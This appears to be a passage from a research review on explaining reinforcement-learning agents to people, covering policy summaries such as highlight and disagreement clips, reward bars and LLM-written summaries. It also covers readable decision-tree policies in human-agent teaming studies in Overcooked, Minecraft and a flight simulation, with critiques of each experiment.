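The ranking depends on how much the agents' final positions differ in value. The software scales each agent's Q-values to between 0 and 1, and has both agents value both final positions. Suppose they value the first agent's final position at 0.8 and 0.7, and the second's at 0.3 and 0.4. The importance of the disagreement is the difference between the totals, 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. If two driving agents overtake a car on different sides and end up in the same place, the importance is zero, even if each gave the other's choice a much lower value than its own.

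Amitai and Amir tested the method with Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river. Their best agent averaged 110,000 points. A second had limited vision and averaged 55,000, while a third had trained for half as long and averaged 50,000. The 74 participants tried to pick the better agent in each pair, using one kind of summary or the other.

The people who saw highlights struggled, even though the best agent scored about twice as much as the others. Their comments suggest they thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. People who saw the disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs (p < 0.001 for both pairs that included the best agent and p = 0.018 for the other). They were no more confident or satisfied than the people who saw highlights.

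The disagreement clips also showed both agents on screen at once, while the highlights showed each agent in a separate video. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from seeing the agents side by side rather than from the choice of situations. Researchers could separate the two effects by running both agents from the states that HIGHLIGHTS selects and showing them side by side.

The method did less well when people had to judge how agents behave rather than which agent is better. In a second experiment, 45 people watched agents drive on a motorway and judged which of two had more of a given trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. Disagreement clips helped significantly in one comparison (p = 0.014), but mainly because the highlights were misleading. The highlights happened to show the distance-keeping agent only in the bottom lane, which the other agent had learned to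 prefer. Most participants found the two kinds of summary equally helpful.

Few researchers have compared agents in this way. Saulières lists 29 works on summarising policies, and only two of them compare one policy with another.

### Adding the agent's reasons to the clips

A clip shows what an agent did at an important moment, but not why. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) added bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent expected. An earlier study had combined such clips with saliency maps, but Septon and colleagues report that the maps added little because people found them hard to interpret.

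Participants were shown summaries of agents trained with different priorities and had to work out what those priorities were, for example whether a driving agent gave more weight to speed or to changing lanes. The experiment used four kinds of summary. Moments were selected either by HIGHLIGHTS or at random, in which case common situations appear most often, and were shown with or without reward bars. Summaries with bars used still pictures because the bars change from moment to moment and would be hard to follow in a video.

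Reward bars helped significantly in both the driving task (127 participants) and Pacman (159 participants). Highlights helped only in Pacman, and only without bars. Overall, highlights with bars were not significantly better than randomly sampled moments with bars. Septon and colleagues suggest that highlights were still useful when an agent had two priorities of nearly equal strength. The table shows how many people correctly identified the agent's priorities in two such cases.

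| Agent | Random sample | Highlights | Random sample with bars | Highlights with bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that valued speed a little more than changing lanes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Pacman agent that valued ghosts a little more than ordinary pills | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

The evidence for this is weak. Septon and colleagues picked out these agents after seeing the results and report no significance tests for them. For the driver, the 95 per cent confidence interval for highlights with bars runs from 41 to 69 per cent and overlaps the interval for the random sample with bars.

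The task also favoured reward bars, because participants had to identify the agent's priorities and the bars nearly displayed the answer. The bars might help much less when people have to predict where the agent will go next. In the experiment by Anderson and colleagues, they improved people's descriptions of an agent but not their predictions.

People's satisfaction did not reflect how much the bars had helped. In Pacman, those who saw bars identified priorities far better than those who saw only highlights, but the average satisfaction ratings in these groups were between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. People who saw only a random sample of play gave an average rating of 4.93. In the driving task, neither confidence nor satisfaction differed between the groups.

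### Summaries written by a language model

Clips suit agents whose play people can watch, but *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that they are a poor way to explain agents that work with other kinds of input, such as personal assistants. People also have to find the pattern in the clips themselves, while a written summary can state it.

*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) generates such summaries with the language model GPT-4 Turbo. Its software records 50 games and turns each observation and action into a sentence. The language model reads the whole record and describes the agent's patterns of behaviour, strengths and weaknesses. It writes ten summaries, and the software chooses one that is neither too close to the average of the ten nor too far from it, because the average tends to be vague.

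The agents moved around small grids with obstacles, keys and doors. One agent could see only a three-by-three area. According to its summary, it moved forward until it met an obstacle, then turned, and it reacted only to nearby objects. This description comes much closer to disclosing the strategy than a clip does, because it gives a general rule with a condition.

Admoni and colleagues checked GPT-4 Turbo's text with six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Each student watched about two minutes of an agent's play and then wrote a summary. The model's text covered 81 per cent of the students' points, counting partial matches as half. The students then reviewed the points that only the model had made. The model's points as a whole scored 82 per cent for correctness on the same scale.

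The students were unable to confirm nearly a fifth of what the model wrote. Admoni and colleagues conclude that it made up very little, and they may be right. Some of the unconfirmed points may have been true, since the model had a record of 50 games and the students saw two minutes of play. Others look like guesses about the agent's thinking, such as the claim in one summary that the agent "frequently checks for walls in its path", which none of the students accepted.

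The user study included 192 people. In the first part, each watched two minutes of full play by an agent and then rated a written summary and a set of highlights. Participants rated the written summary better on every question, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5 per cent thought it was better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Some liked that it explained why the agent acted as it did.

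In the second part, participants read a written summary of an agent or watched highlights of its play, then tried to identify the agent from three short videos. They did this for three agents, one of which moved at random. Both groups did better than guessing, but their accuracy did not differ significantly for any agent (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). For the agent with limited sight, participants who read the summary were significantly more confident than those who watched highlights (p < 0.001).

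People strongly preferred the text but did not demonstrably learn more from it. The test may have been too narrow to show an advantage. Participants had to pick an agent out of three videos, which is easier for people who have just watched clips of it. A written rule should help more with predicting what the agent will do in a new situation, which participants did not have to do. Newer language models can process far more than 50 short games and would probably make fewer mistakes. But readers would still struggle to spot the rest, especially in a summary they found clear and satisfying. Admoni and colleagues propose attaching a clip to each pattern the model describes, so that people could at least check it.

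### What critical moments leave out

A summary of critical moments is a biased sample of play by design. For example, a Pacman agent might spend 2 per cent of its time near a ghost but appear near one in all five clips. People who watch the clips will learn how it behaves in danger, but they may also think it is nearly always in danger, and they will have little idea how it clears the rest of the maze.

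Five clips are also too few to show how often an agent succeeds, even at critical moments. Suppose an agent escapes from 90 per cent of its encounters with ghosts and the outcomes of the five clips are independent. Then there is a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that every clip shows an escape, which makes the agent look infallible. Otherwise, people see at least one failure in five clips and may conclude that the agent fails at least 20 per cent of the time. If two equally good agents each get such a summary, there is a 48 per cent chance that exactly one of the summaries includes a failure. Seeing the weaker agent get eaten helped people in Amir and Amir's second experiment, but a summary of a better agent could have included the same kind of clip.

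Amitai and Amir's experiments show how clips can give a wrong impression of an agent, however the clips are chosen. One clip chosen by Highlights made the best Frogger agent look indecisive. Disagreement clips caused problems in the driving task, where one agent had learned to drive fast while keeping well back from the car in front. In the clips its lane happened to be empty, so it drove faster than its rival and may have seemed less careful about keeping its distance.

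HIGHLIGHTS relies on the agent's own Q-values, so it can also miss situations that the agent misjudges, which are the ones where the agent is most likely to fail. In the earlier example, suppose a ghost is waiting around the corner from the empty corridor and the agent has not learned to look out for it. The Q-values stay at 50, 48 and 47, the importance stays at 3, and the summary leaves out the clip in which the agent is about to be eaten. Poorly trained agents are the most likely to have such blind spots, and they are also the agents people most need to be warned about. Amir and Amir suggest combining the importance scores of several agents, which would help unless the agents all share the same blind spot.

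They also recommend telling people how likely each situation is. A caption such as "this happens about once every three games" would be easy to add, and an experiment could test whether it corrects people's estimates without making them worse at choosing the better agent. In addition to important moments, Sequeira and Gervasio's software looks for situations that the agent meets unusually often or rarely, and for those where it is confident or undecided. Indecision may reveal an agent's limitations even when the Q-values are too close together for the moment to count as important under HIGHLIGHTS.

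Random clips give a fairer picture of ordinary play than highlights do, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who wants to know what an agent usually does. In Septon and colleagues' driving task, people learned as much from random clips as from highlights. But a random sample of five clips will probably miss the rare emergencies, which people need to see if they have to decide when to take over from the agent.

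## Giving a teammate the agent's whole policy to read

People who see only selected examples of an agent's play have to guess how it plays the rest of the time. Letting them read the whole policy removes that guesswork, because the policy covers every situation the agent can reach. Researchers have tried this mainly with teammates in cooperative games. The policy has to be short enough to read, and the teammate needs time to read it.

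### Turning a policy into a tree

The usual readable form of a policy is a decision tree. As *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) explains, each internal node of the tree compares one feature of the game's state with a cut-off value, and each leaf holds an action. The agent starts at the top, follows the branch that fits the current state at each node, and takes the action at the leaf it reaches.

Researchers often study teamwork with Overcooked, for example, a cooking game in which two players share a kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish, fill it and deliver it. The tree below shows what an agent does when its hands are empty. It is a simplified part of a policy tree from *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026).

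| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does any pot need more onions? | Fetch an onion | Go to question 2 |
| 2. Is any soup ready? | Go to question 3 | Fetch an onion |
| 3. Does the agent expect its teammate to fetch a dish? | Fetch an onion | Fetch a dish |

Suppose the only pot contains finished soup and the teammate is walking towards the onions. The answer to question 1 is no, because the pot is full. The answer to question 2 is yes and the answer to question 3 is no, so the agent fetches a dish.

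A status message such as "fetching a dish" would show the teammate only what the agent is doing. The tree also shows that the agent would have started on the next soup if it had expected the teammate to fetch the dish. The teammate can use this to divide the work.

Agents can learn trees like this by reinforcement learning. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, trained two for Overcooked. Yes-or-no questions are hard to train, because a small adjustment to one usually makes no difference to the agent's play. Each node therefore has a soft version, whose answer is a number between 0 and 1:

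y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x lists the features of the state, w gives each feature a weight, b is the cut-off, and α sets how sharply the answer moves from 0 to 1. When the agent acts, the software reduces the node to one feature and a yes-or-no answer. It uses the soft version only to calculate how to adjust the weights.

The trees started with 256 leaves because larger trees learned better. After training, the software removed branches that the agent could never reach. For example, once one node has checked that no soup is ready, a later node that checks again is redundant. This shrank one tree to two leaves and the other to three without changing how the agents played.

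### What a small tree loses

Pruning didn't reduce these agents' performance, but using a tree instead of a neural network may have reduced it a lot. Paleja and colleagues also trained neural networks for the same two kitchens. In Forced Coordination, a barrier separates the players, so they have to pass each other items. In Optional Collaboration, they can work alone but earn more by sharing ingredients. The table shows average scores over 50 simulated games.

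| Kitchen | Tree | Neural network | Tree's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 | 22% |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 | 42% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trees, because each tree had practised with only one partner, while the networks had practised with a large population of them. A readable strategy can also be strong. In Optional Collaboration, two programs that followed a simple hand-written plan for sharing ingredients scored 408, well above the neural network's score. Part of the difficulty seems to be getting a tree to learn a good strategy.

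Some tasks need large trees. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a tree needed at most eight leaves for the best possible play in a simple game about crossing a frozen lake, but at least 128 to swing up a pole and balance it on a cart. A tree with 128 leaves and two branches at each node contains 127 questions. If the tree were balanced, a person could trace one decision in about seven steps, but could hardly keep the whole strategy in mind. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) cites an argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network.

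Researchers also keep trees small by leaving out detail. The Overcooked trees use 13 yes-or-no features, such as what each player is holding, and actions such as "get an onion". A separate route planner chooses each step, so someone who has read the whole tree still doesn't know which way the agent will walk around the counter. This matters in a narrow kitchen where players block each other.

### Watching an agent in Minecraft

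In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2022) gave people an agent's decision trees during a game of Minecraft, in which players gather materials and build things. The team had to build a four-level house from 89 pieces. The agent could collect wood and stone, craft some items and leave supplies in a shared chest, but only the person could build.

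The agent had two trees, each with four leaves. It used the first to infer what the person was doing and the second to choose its own action. The researchers had written both by hand and tuned them in a pilot study with 30 people to make the agent helpful. Only the second tree changed as the house progressed through five phases.

The researchers compared three displays:

- With no information, people saw only the game and a view of the agent's screen.
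- With a status display, they also saw short phrases such as "Chop Birch Wood" and "Human is Building".
- With a tree display, they saw the current trees, with the active branches highlighted.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each display. Every two minutes, the researchers interrupted them to test their situation awareness at the three levels on which the SAT framework is based (perceiving, comprehending and projecting). They asked, for instance, how much wood was in the chest, whether the agent took that amount into account, and what would have to be true for the agent to mine cobblestone.

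| What people had to know | Status compared with no information | Tree compared with no information |
|---|---|---|
| The current situation | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| How the agent decides | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| What it will do, and under what conditions | No significant difference reported | Better (p < 0.05) |

People who saw the trees also better understood how the agent decides than those who saw only its status (p < 0.05). The trees contained the answers to many of the questions testing this understanding, so the result mainly shows that people could read and remember them. That is still useful to know, since the reward bars and saliency maps in Anderson and colleagues' experiment did not visibly improve predictions. But the people who saw the trees were only watching and had no other task to attend to.

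### Building with the agent

In the second experiment, 30 people built the house themselves, once with each display. All had played Minecraft for at least 20 hours. They first built the house alone to learn the task, and before using the trees they had to answer questions showing they could read one. The researchers told them they would meet three different agents, but all three followed the same policy. Half the participants saw information about both of the agent's trees, and the other half only about the tree that chose its actions.

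The researchers measured performance by how long the team took to finish. People's times when building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

| Comparison | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Status or tree, compared with no information | Status faster (p < 0.05), tree no benefit | Slower with information (p < 0.05) |
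| Status compared with tree | Status faster (p < 0.05) | No difference reported |
| Information about both trees, compared with one | No significant difference | Slower with both (p < 0.05) |

The result for experts appears to combine the status and tree displays, so it doesn't show that the trees alone slowed them down. The groups were also small, and the researchers divided people into experts and novices only after seeing their building times. The opposite effects on the two groups justify another experiment, but they are too uncertain to use as a design rule.

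Participants rated the agent with the tree display as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent with no display, and felt closer to it, even though the trees had not made either group faster. Likeability did not change significantly. Paleja and colleagues write in their discussion that all users also found the agent with the tree display more trustworthy, but their analysis supports this only for the 15 people who saw information about one tree.

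### The cost of reading while playing

Players have to look away from the game to read a tree. The Minecraft trees were at the bottom of the screen, below the view in which people were building. To use them, a player had to look down, find the highlighted branch, work out what it meant for the next few moves and then find their place in the game again. If this took three seconds and the player did it 40 times, they would spend two minutes on the tree. It would be worth reading only if it saved more than that in wasted trips and duplicated work.

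Experts probably had less to gain from reading the policy, because they could often guess the agent's next move. The agent behaved helpfully, they could see its screen, and they knew what the house needed. They may also have given up more progress with each glance, because they could get more done in three seconds.

The agent's second tree also changed with each phase of the building, so people had to read it again each time. The display showed only the tree for the current phase, so even people who saw both trees did not get the complete policy in advance.

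Paleja and colleagues attribute the novices' results with the trees to information overload and the experts' results to distraction. Both explanations are reasonable, but participants' ratings of their own workload did not differ significantly between displays. Perhaps people lose time without feeling they are working harder. Eye tracking would show how long participants looked at the trees and whether the slowest teams looked at them most.

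### Reading the tree or changing it

In the Overcooked experiment by Paleja and colleagues, people read the agent's tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to do. The 50 participants were divided equally among five conditions. Each person played four rounds in each kitchen, aiming for the highest score in the last round.

| Condition | Agent | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | The person could change the tree, then saw the new version |
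| Self-adjusting | Tree | The agent trained for five minutes on the person's play, then the person saw its tree |
| Read only | Tree | The person saw the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | Same tree as in "read only" | The person saw nothing about the policy |
| Network | Neural network | The person saw nothing about the policy |

People in the "edit" condition could add or remove questions, choose different actions and change the probability of each action. Their trees could have up to 16 leaves, and they had no time limit.

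The agent was identical in the "read only" and "hidden tree" conditions, so comparing them isolates the effect of being able to read the tree. Paleja and colleagues found that seeing the tree did not improve performance. Comparing "edit" with "read only" isolates the effect of being able to change it. In Optional Collaboration, people who could edit the tree did better than those who could only read it, both in their best round (p < 0.05) and in the last. Their scores also improved significantly over the four rounds (p < 0.01). In Forced Coordination, editing gave no significant advantage.

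So being able to edit the tree made the difference, at least in one kitchen, and reading it was not enough to raise scores. Readability may still have helped the people who edited, since they could hardly have changed a tree they couldn't read. The experiment can't rule this out, because no condition let people change the agent without seeing its policy, for example by giving it spoken instructions.

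It was also a weak test of readability. These trees had only two or three leaves, so attentive players may have worked out most of the policy from the agent's moves. Knowing the policy may not have helped much if the agent played badly whatever the players did. With ten people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

Editing did not fully make up for the trees' weaker play. The neural network did significantly better than all four tree conditions in Forced Coordination, and better than all except "edit" in Optional Collaboration. No condition came near the hand-written plan's 408 points. But a few people who edited their agent in Forced Coordination beat the network's best scores in the last two rounds, so some could use the controls well.

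Those people may have had the right background, since participants in Optional Collaboration who were familiar with decision trees improved more (p < 0.01). The editing software got an average usability score of 58, but some people rated it above 75 and others below 35. Most participants were engineering students, so the general public would probably find it harder.

Opinions followed performance more closely than in Minecraft. In Optional Collaboration, people found working with the editable tree more fluent than working with the hidden tree (p < 0.01). Paleja and colleagues report no significant difference in ratings between the hidden tree and the read-only tree, or between the editable tree and the neural network, although people knew nothing about how the network worked.

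### Subtasks from a hierarchical policy

The Minecraft agent followed rules that researchers had written. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) studied whether explanations would also help with an agent that had learned to play well by itself. Their Overcooked agent had a two-level policy. A "manager" network chose one of 12 subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a "worker" network chose the steps to carry it out.

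This structure makes the agent's current subtask easy to report, but the rule for choosing subtasks remains hidden in a neural network. People therefore saw something closer to the Minecraft status display than to a readable policy. Continuous messages had overwhelmed people in a pilot study, so the software sent at most one every six seconds, at moments such as when the person was in the agent's way or the agent changed subtask.

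The experiment included 38 people, most of whom played video games regularly. Fourteen got no messages, 14 saw them as text below the game and ten heard them from a synthetic voice. Everyone played four 80-second sessions.

| | No messages | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per session | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (out of 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

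The messages did not significantly affect scores (p = 0.136) or the rate of improvement (p = 0.087, with text and audio combined). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have helped people adapt to the agent faster. But judging from the averages and slopes, people with messages started at about 100 points and finished at about 128, while people without them started at about 118 and finished at about 132. Those with messages may have improved faster only because they started further behind. The messages could have caused the poor start, but with so few people it could also be chance.

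The clearest effect was that people who heard the messages felt less of a bond with the agent than those who read them (p = 0.017) or got none (p < 0.001), even though their scores were similar. In Minecraft, by contrast, people thought better of an agent that explained itself, even when they gained nothing from the explanations.

A likely reason is that the agent often abandoned the subtask it had just announced. The manager made a new choice at every time step, so a message such as "I'm going to get an onion" could be out of date almost immediately. One person who read the messages noticed that the agent repeatedly announced one action and then did another. Others didn't notice the text display until the later sessions, whereas the voice was impossible to miss. The Minecraft agent finished each action before choosing another, so people could rely on its status display.

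Fernandes and Sardinha also think that hearing an agent speak leads people to expect it to keep to its plans. That may be right, but people may instead have disliked the synthetic voice, which varied between browsers. Testing an agent that spoke just as often but always finished the subtask it announced would separate the two explanations.

### Trees written by a language model

A language model can write a readable policy directly. In the method developed by Zhang and colleagues, the model GPT-4o writes two sets of if-then rules for Overcooked, one to predict what the partner will do and one to choose the agent's action. The process works as follows:

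1. GPT-4o writes the rules in words and then turns them into a computer program.
2. The program plays the game with a simulated partner, and the software records what happened.
3. If the score is at least as good as the best so far, the software keeps the new version. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one.
4. GPT-4o reads the record, picks the branch that did the most damage and suggests a change to it. The process then repeats, up to ten times in all.

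In one kitchen, the first version sent an empty-handed agent to fetch a dish whenever soup was ready, even if a pot still needed onions. GPT-4o changed that rule and two others, and the average score rose from 160 to 187. GPT-4o did the job that people had done in the "edit" condition, with the advantage of a detailed record of each game.

The finished program plays without consulting the language model, so it responds quickly. With simulated partners, it scored 35 per cent more than the average of eight other methods. Going by the published scores, it beat the best of them, which consults a language model during play, by about 6 per cent. On average, it also scored well above the neural networks in the comparison, so a readable policy can still play well.

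Zhang and colleagues had twenty volunteers play with the agent and with other agents. The agent had the highest average score in all five kitchens. The researchers recorded only scores, and they do not report showing anyone the agent's rules or asking whether people understood them.

This seems to need testing, because the final published version has about 20 rules, some of which overlap. If the agent's hands are empty, the pots are full, soup is ready and the agent last predicted that its partner would fetch a dish, one rule sends the agent for an onion and a later one sends it for a dish. The program can resolve the conflict by using the first rule that applies, but a reader would have to know to do the same. Researchers could give people the rules and ask what the agent would do in a series of situations. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement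 Learning* (2019) describes a test of this kind, in which 15 people traced the decisions of a tree, a list of rules and a small neural network.

### Before, during or after play

Reading a policy before play takes no time during the game, but people have to remember what they read. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested this approach with 60 people who each flew a simulated aircraft alongside one flown by an agent. Each team had to identify targets and their weapons, which could damage an aircraft that approached them. One group read a six-page description of the agent's rules, strengths and weaknesses. A second group practised with the agent for one round, and a third did neither.

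| | Description | Practice | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per round | 1,287 | 1,295 | 1,275 |
| Questions about the agent answered correctly (of 3) | 1.85 | 1.84 | 1.50 |

Neither the scores nor the answers differed significantly between the groups. Under one rule, the agent moves to another quarter of the map only if that quarter contains at least seven more unknown targets than any other. When asked about a quarter with six more, only 45 per cent of those who had read the description answered correctly. Like the people who misused grim trigger, they had been told the rule but often failed to apply it correctly. Most participants said that the formulas behind such rules were too complicated to use during play.

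People who read the description learned that the agent's aircraft was harder to damage, and gave it the dangerous work sooner than people who had neither read nor practised. But eight of the 20 readers needed a round or two before they could use what they had read. Many also stuck to a safe plan that earned about 1,300 points but missed the bonus for finishing early, which required them to take some risks themselves. People who had practised with the agent were more willing to experiment with its automatic mode.

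Information about the agent shown during play is there when people need it, but they have to divide their attention between it and the game. Time pressure is not the only reason it may fail to help. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), 279 people walked to a work station while an agent tried to guess which one and bring the right tool. Some could always see which stations the agent still considered possible, some could check by clicking a button, and some never could. The score counted steps rather than seconds, so people could stop and look without losing points. The information still made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965) or to satisfaction (p = 0.11), although people who had it more often described trying to steer the agent in their written comments. The display showed the agent's beliefs and not its policy, but the result suggests that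 removing time pressure would not by itself make disclosure useful.

Timing also matters for explanations of single actions. *Explainable robotic systems* (2020) describes a study of automated driving that compared explanations given seven seconds before, one second before and seven seconds after an action. People understood more when the explanation came earlier. *Online Explanation Generation for Human-Robot Teaming* (2019) proposes spreading a long explanation throughout the task so that it takes less mental effort to follow, and reports better performance and lower workload.

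Reading after a round lets people connect the policy with moves they have just seen and plan for the next round. In Overcooked, reading a complete tree between rounds did not raise scores unless people could also change the agent, even though this should be the easiest time to use one. We can't tell from these experiments which time is best, because they also differed in the game, the agent and the amount of information. A fair test would give everyone the same agent and the same tree, and vary only whether they read it before the first round, during play or between rounds. The tree would have to be complicated enough that people couldn't work it out from a few moves, and the agent good enough to be worth coordinating with.

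A full policy could also be easier to study before play or between rounds, and people still learning the game could get short status messages as they play. Bowers and colleagues similarly recommend combining a written description with structured training and free practice, but they did not test the combination.
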